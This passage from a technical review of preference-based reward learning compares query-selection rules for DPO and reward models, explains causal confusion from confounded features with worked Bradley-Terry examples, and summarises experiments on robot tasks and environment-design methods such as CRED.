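| A likely best and a likely worst response | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| The largest gap that is still plausible | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| The best and worst after judging all 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
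| A small and a large model from one family, no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

For training a policy, the rules that selected pairs with a large difference in quality did far better than random selection, and the rules that selected for uncertainty or for two strong answers did worse. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large gaps worked better than training on 60,000 random pairs. The advantage held on three other collections of up to 272,000 prompts, and the same rules stayed near the top when the researchers replaced DPO with two related algorithms. Random selection did much better with those algorithms than with DPO, but only with many labels.

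The gains for reward models are less certain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated two of the large-gap rules with five seeds, the policies improved by 11.4 and 10.1 points, still more than double the improvement with random selection. The reward models improved by an average of 27.7 and 28.2, about the same as the 27.8 with random selection in the main comparison.

### Why the studies disagree

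The candidate pool explains much of why Oh and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues got different results. Both tested rules that look for pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Melikidze and colleagues used responses from thirty models of very different ability, so the pool contained real gaps. Oh and colleagues used responses from one policy. One model's responses to the same prompt tend to be about equally good, so a large predicted gap between them may be mostly prediction error. Oh and colleagues also do not report how many responses the policy wrote per prompt, so the size of their pool is unclear.

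Their random baseline was also strong because it drew from the policy's current responses, and the robot experiments had shown how much recent behaviour helps. Zhao and Jun's random baseline drew from a fixed set of older responses, which leaves a selection rule more room for improvement. But Muldrew and colleagues also drew from current responses and still found gains, so the baseline cannot be the whole explanation. They used weaker models and stopped at 768 labels, by which point the margin rule's lead on IMDB had shrunk from six points to two.

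Whether the labels train a policy or a reward model matters as much as where the pairs come from. In the test with 30 models, pairing a small model with a large one gave the best policy and the worst reward model, from the same prompts and the same pool of responses. A likely reason is that DPO raises the probability of the winning response and lowers that of the losing one, so if both are good, it pushes the policy away from a good answer. A reward model only has to rank the two, and close comparisons teach it distinctions that obvious ones can't. Zhao and Jun's rule, which favours undecided pairs, might therefore improve a reward model but choose poor pairs for DPO. They did not train a policy, and they leave open how the reward model's accuracy would affect one.

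## Whether a learned reward holds in another environment

Selecting pairs by disagreement beat random selection on the four-legged Quadruped but only tied with it on Walker, so the rule's advantage did not carry over. Whether a learned reward function carries over is a separate problem. A rule might beat random selection in every environment and still produce rewards that mislead an agent in a new house or on a different map. McKinney and colleagues found that frozen reward functions could fail when used to train new agents, even in the environment where they were learned.

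Queries affect this second failure because the answers determine which reward functions remain plausible, and the environment determines which queries are possible.

### Two features that always occur together

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough for toys. Every query shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the rater always prefers the clip in which the arm picks up the large one. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of size and redness, and the large red box has one unit more of each. The feature difference is then $\varphi = (1, 1)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

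$$P(\text{large red} \succ \text{small blue}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-(w_{\text{size}} + w_{\text{red}})\big)}.$$

The raters' answers depend only on the sum of the size and colour weights, so a thousand answers would measure that sum precisely but leave the split between size and colour unknown. The table shows four reward functions whose weights add up to 2, with their predictions for the training boxes and for a new scene where the large box is blue and the small one is red.

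| Weight on size | Weight on redness | Prefers the large box, training colours | Prefers the large box, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | −1 | 88% | 98% |

The four functions agree on every pair that the first environment can produce, so every such pair has zero disagreement and zero information gain. A rule that stops querying when no query is informative enough to justify the rater's effort would stop here, without settling whether the reward depends on size or colour. A single pair with swapped colours would help settle this. If the first and third functions were the only candidates and equally likely, the rater's answer would provide 0.47 bits of information.

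Size and redness are confounded in this environment, meaning they vary together and their effects cannot be separated using the data. In the resulting error, called causal confusion, a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies what the rater cares about.

Hwang and colleagues tested the example with two cubes on a table and four tasks. Each task required the robot to handle the larger cube, which was always red in two of the tasks and always blue in the other two. The table shows how often the reward model ranked a pair of trajectories correctly, averaged over three runs.

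| Task | Object data, usual colours | Object data, swapped | Images, usual colours | Images, swapped | Images, swapped, one model for all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 98% | 54% | 83% | 17% | 53% |
| Push | 100% | 99% | 100% | 61% | 87% |
| Place | 100% | 83% | 98% | 46% | 83% |
| Pull | 100% | 87% | 100% | 5% | 59% |

A score far below 50% means the model followed colour and got most answers wrong. This happened mostly with camera images, where colour is easy to detect. Training one model on all four tasks raised the scores, probably because red no longer matched the right answer in every task. But the model also received a description of each task, so it could still have learned to prefer red when picking and blue when pushing.

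When Hwang and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task, using the same scenes, models trained on comparisons alone improved only marginally. They then attached a reason to each answer ("the cube is larger") and trained the model to predict the preference from the part of its representation that matched the reason. Accuracy on the swapped picking task, with object data, rose to 82% with 1,000 comparisons and 91% with 2,000. A program wrote the reasons without error, whereas human raters may make mistakes.

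### When the overlap is strong but not complete

Most features in real data overlap only partly. If the differences in two features follow a bell curve with correlation $\rho$, the share of random pairs in which one feature favours the first clip and the other favours the second is

$$\frac12 - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

Two features favor different trajectories in 50% of pairs when the features are unrelated, 30% at a correlation of 0.6, 14% at 0.9 and under 5% at 0.99. These conflicting pairs are the most informative about which feature matters more. Active selection can therefore help most when the correlation is strong but below 1, because random selection then mostly picks pairs in which both features favor the same trajectory. At a correlation of exactly 1, no conflicting pairs exist, so active selection has none to choose.

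Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, used language model responses to measure how much correlation between two qualities harms a learned reward. Their simulated rater's reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They trained reward models on sets with different correlations between the two, then tested them on new pairs of the same kind and on pairs with a negative correlation.

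| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy, same kind of pairs | Accuracy, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy falls by less than two points on the ordinary test but by almost seven on the reversed pairs, so the ordinary test barely reveals the problem. The correlation between the two qualities is 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback collection, the source of the data.

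The raters' goals can also be confounded with the prompts. In another experiment, the training data paired helpfulness only with ordinary requests and harmlessness only with prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar swapped the prompts between the two goals, the accuracy of all three of their reward models fell to just under 55%. They recommend deliberately varying the features of responses when collecting comparisons, but they did not test a selection rule that does so.

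### High accuracy and failed policies

Confounding is most harmful when an agent optimises the learned reward, because optimisation steers the agent towards behaviour the model overrates. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. An appendix adds Lunar Lander and the simulated cheetah.

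The reward models received the features that determine the true reward, along with distractors that do not affect it. Reacher's true reward depends on the distance from the fingertip to the target and on the torques at the two joints. Its distractors were the angles and speeds of the joints and the target's coordinates. For Feeding, the distractors included the robot's joint angles and the position of the person's head.

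Tien and colleagues varied the behaviour by replacing between 0% and 100% of an expert policy's actions with random ones. An error-free simulated rater compared every pair among 40, 120 or 324 trajectories, making 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. The researchers tested each reward model on 1,770 pairs from separate trajectories, trained a new policy on it, and measured that policy's true return. The table gives averages over three runs for the smallest and largest datasets.

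| Task | Comparisons | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Return, learned reward | Return, true reward | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | −13.3 | −5.6 | 4% | 83% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | −153 | 129 | 6% | 99% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | −27 | 129 | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | −57 | 248 | 0% | 97% |
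| Itch Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | −47 | 248 | 1% | 97% |
| Lunar Lander | 780 | 92.1% | −5,496 | 179 | not defined | not defined |
| Lunar Lander | 52,326 | 94.3% | −747 | 179 | not defined | not defined |

On the three main tasks, the learned reward gave the failed policy a higher score than it gave the policy trained on the true reward, so weak reinforcement learning did not cause the failure. In Reacher with the largest dataset, the failed policy scored 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4.

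The policy trained on the learned reward made the Reacher arm fold up and spin. Joint speed correlated slightly with higher reward in the training data, so the model gave it a small positive weight. The training trajectories never contained very high speeds, but the new policy could reach them, and at those speeds even a small weight was enough to outweigh the distance to the target. Removing the distractor features greatly improved the policy, and it performed worse the more of them Tien and colleagues left in.

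The feeding task failed because the model learned the wrong function of a relevant feature. Let $d$ be the spoon's position along the line through the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward falls with the distance between spoon and mouth, so along this line it follows $-|d|$. Nearly every recorded trajectory approached from the front, where $-|d|$ and $d$ are equal. A spoon 20 centimetres in front of the mouth scores −20 under either formula, but a spoon 20 centimetres behind it scores −20 under $-|d|$ and +20 under $d$. The model learned something close to $d$, and the robot moved the spoon past the person's head. Removing distractors did not fix this, because both formulas use the same feature.

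The held-out pairs could not reveal either error because they came from the same mixture of expert and random actions as the training pairs. Tien and colleagues also found that policies were much worse when simulated raters made some mistakes, even when test accuracy was at least as high as with an error-free rater.

### More comparisons and newer ones

Going from 780 to 52,326 comparisons raised held-out accuracy on every task, but Feeding was the only task where the success rate rose above half. The 67-fold increase in comparisons overstates how much new evidence there was, because the number of different trajectories grew only eightfold, from 40 to 324. Error-free answers about all pairs of 324 trajectories give only a ranking of them, which contains at most about 2,240 bits of information.

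The cheetah was a partial exception. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was directly available to the model. With 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward correctly ranked the expert policy above the newly trained one. The new policy earned only 1,237, against 3,447 for the expert, but Tien and colleagues attributed the gap to the reinforcement learning.

Tien and colleagues also tried comparisons from the agent's current behaviour, which had worked for Christiano and colleagues. In each of 50 rounds, they drew ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original set, and trained the reward model and the policy a little further. Test error stayed very low, but the policies remained poor. This is evidence against relying on fresh queries alone, though they call the test preliminary, and it used every pair instead of an active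 rule for choosing pairs.

The result is surprising because raters in these environments can be shown the right comparison, such as a spinning arm against one that reaches the target. That isn't possible for the size and colour of boxes that never change. Some of the failures may therefore come from limits on what the network can learn. On Itch Scratching, the policy failed even with more data, larger networks and no distractors, but improved drastically when the researchers added a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch. The policy did worse when they penalised it for leaving the region covered by the comparisons.

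### Choosing the environment along with the pair

If no pair in an environment can separate two features, a learner can look for another environment. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It maintains a distribution over the weights and runs two nested searches.

For a given environment, the inner search samples many weight vectors from the current distribution, keeps a few that point in very different directions, and computes the best trajectory for each. It then calculates the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and returns the pair with the highest gain. The outer search chooses environments by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and next tries the environment whose predicted score plus uncertainty is highest.

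The box example shows why the two searches belong together. Suppose one weight vector rewards only size and another rewards only redness. With the training colours, both lead the arm to the large red box, so the two clips are identical and comparing them gives no information. With the colours swapped, one leads to the large blue box and the other to the small red one, so the rater's choice shows which vector better matches their preference. However, the search can only vary what the designer has made adjustable, so a program that could move the boxes but not recolour them would never find this query.

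The 2026 experiments used three simulated tasks and ten simulated users with different weights.

| Task | What the rater cares about | What the method can change |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Approach side and landing speed | Wind strength |
| Carrying coffee over a table | Which objects the arm passes over, and path length | Positions of the objects |
| Delivery through streets | Path length and type of surface | Surface of the streets on the shortest route |

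One baseline picked the pair of random trajectories with the highest information gain. Another, modelled on the 2017 system, trained a policy on the average of the weight distribution and added random actions. Accuracy was the correlation between true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values. CRED was the most accurate in all three environments, reaching 0.998 on Lunar Lander, 0.979 on the table and 0.906 on the streets, while the policy-based baseline levelled off at about 0.6.

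Removing either search made learning slower or less accurate. Choosing environments at random was usually worse than searching for them, except on the street task, where random trajectories in random environments were competitive with CRED. Varied environments may supply much of the benefit there, just as a varied pool often helped more than a clever selection rule. However, some of those random trajectories never reached the goal, and people found them harder to compare.

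In a study with 25 people, each answered six queries per method on the table and street tasks. On the table task, the median correlation was 0.97 for CRED, 0.75 for random trajectories in random environments, and 0.51 for the policy-based baseline. On the street task, the medians were 0.78, 0.57, and 0.38. The difference between CRED and random trajectories in random environments was not significant on the table task. Participants received instructions on what to prefer, such as avoiding electronics, so the study measured how well CRED recovered a given reward rather than their own preferences.

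A high correlation over a grid does not guarantee good behaviour in a new environment. The tests on unseen maps used an earlier version of the method, from Tung, Hayes and Roncone's *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025). In the first test, a robot crossed a 15-by-15 grid of brick, gravel, sand and grass. The baselines asked all their queries on one map, while CRED could alter the terrain, and every method then planned on three other maps. In the second, the method learned on an invented network of 9 junctions and planned on real streets, where distances were up to 80 times longer. The table shows how far the resulting policies fell short of the best possible reward, as a percentage, with standard deviations.

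| Method | Grid, new maps | Real streets |
|---|---|---|
| Random trajectories | 4.43 ± 13.49 | 0.33 ± 1.28 |
| Policy for the average weights | 6.32 ± 17.05 | 0.62 ± 2.35 |
| The same policy, with environment search | 4.77 ± 15.26 | 3.49 ± 10.62 |
| Trajectories from sampled weights, no environment search | 4.54 ± 13.88 | 1.72 ± 7.49 |
| CRED | 0.70 ± 6.58 | 0.01 ± 0.05 |

On the grid, CRED's advantage was statistically significant, and neither search helped much alone. On the streets, every method came within 4% of the best reward, and the differences from CRED were not significant. These tests did not include random environments, so they cannot show how much of the benefit came from searching for environments and how much came from varying them. They also assume that the designer knows all the relevant features and that a person's weights are the same everywhere. A person who dislikes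 grass only when it rains would violate the second assumption.

A person can also correct a robot by changing the scene. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) replay a robot's motion while the user moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. In one test, a cup stood beside a laptop, and the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. When the correction moved the robot away from both objects, none of the models tested learned which one to avoid. Moving the laptop while keeping the robot's path fixed let one model learn a reward close to the true one, but the others still failed or marked too large an area as dangerous. The researchers supplied the edits themselves.

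### Aiming queries at what the demonstrations missed

Data from before the first query can hide a feature as effectively as the environment can. *Asking Smarter Questions* corrects the starting distribution to steer queries toward neglected features. Its largest gain over standard active learning came after four queries, in a scene where the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and the direction a utensil pointed. Across all 20 combinations of scenes and neglected features, the average gain was 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The measure was the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned weights ranked highest.

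Much of the gain came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features. Holding the irrelevant weights near zero helped less by itself. The correction depends on identifying the neglected features accurately, because flagging a well-taught feature as neglected discards good evidence that the queries must then replace.

When the robot explains which feature to focus on, Merker and colleagues' formula for the answer takes that instruction literally:

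$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, \varphi_l\big)}.$$

Here $\beta_l$ is how much attention the rater gives feature $l$. Without an explanation, $\beta_l$ is the same for every feature. An explanation leaves it unchanged for the neglected features and sets it to zero for all the others.

Raters may not be able to ignore the rest of the scene. Suppose a rater gives a weight of 1 each to keeping a cup away from people and keeping it away from a laptop. Clip A is one unit farther from the person than clip B but three units closer to the laptop. The rater would choose A 73% of the time if they considered only the person, but B 88% of the time if they weighed both. The formula would treat choosing B as evidence that the rater wants the cup nearer to people.

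When one feature had been neglected, performance with explanations peaked after a few queries and then declined, even though the simulated raters followed the instruction perfectly. When the starting distribution was uncorrected, performance leveled off lower with explanations than with ordinary questions. Answers about one feature don't show how to weigh it against the others. The weight vector also has a maximum length of 1, so as the neglected weight grew, the well-taught weights shrank. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the rater's attention as the questions get settled, but have not tested it.

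The user study had 12 participants, who answered ten queries per task. The explanations improved the learned reward and made the queries easier to answer. But one participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another preferred to balance all the features. The researchers correctly specified which feature the demonstrations had neglected, so the study did not test the effect of naming the wrong one.

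These experiments tested the learned rewards on new trajectories, but only in the same scenes. The scene also limited which comparisons were available. When the researchers moved to a real robot arm carrying a knife in a kitchen, their simulated kitchen contained few trajectories that stayed clear of both the stove and the cat, because the arm could reach only a small space. As a result, few comparisons could teach the robot to balance avoiding the stove with avoiding the cat.
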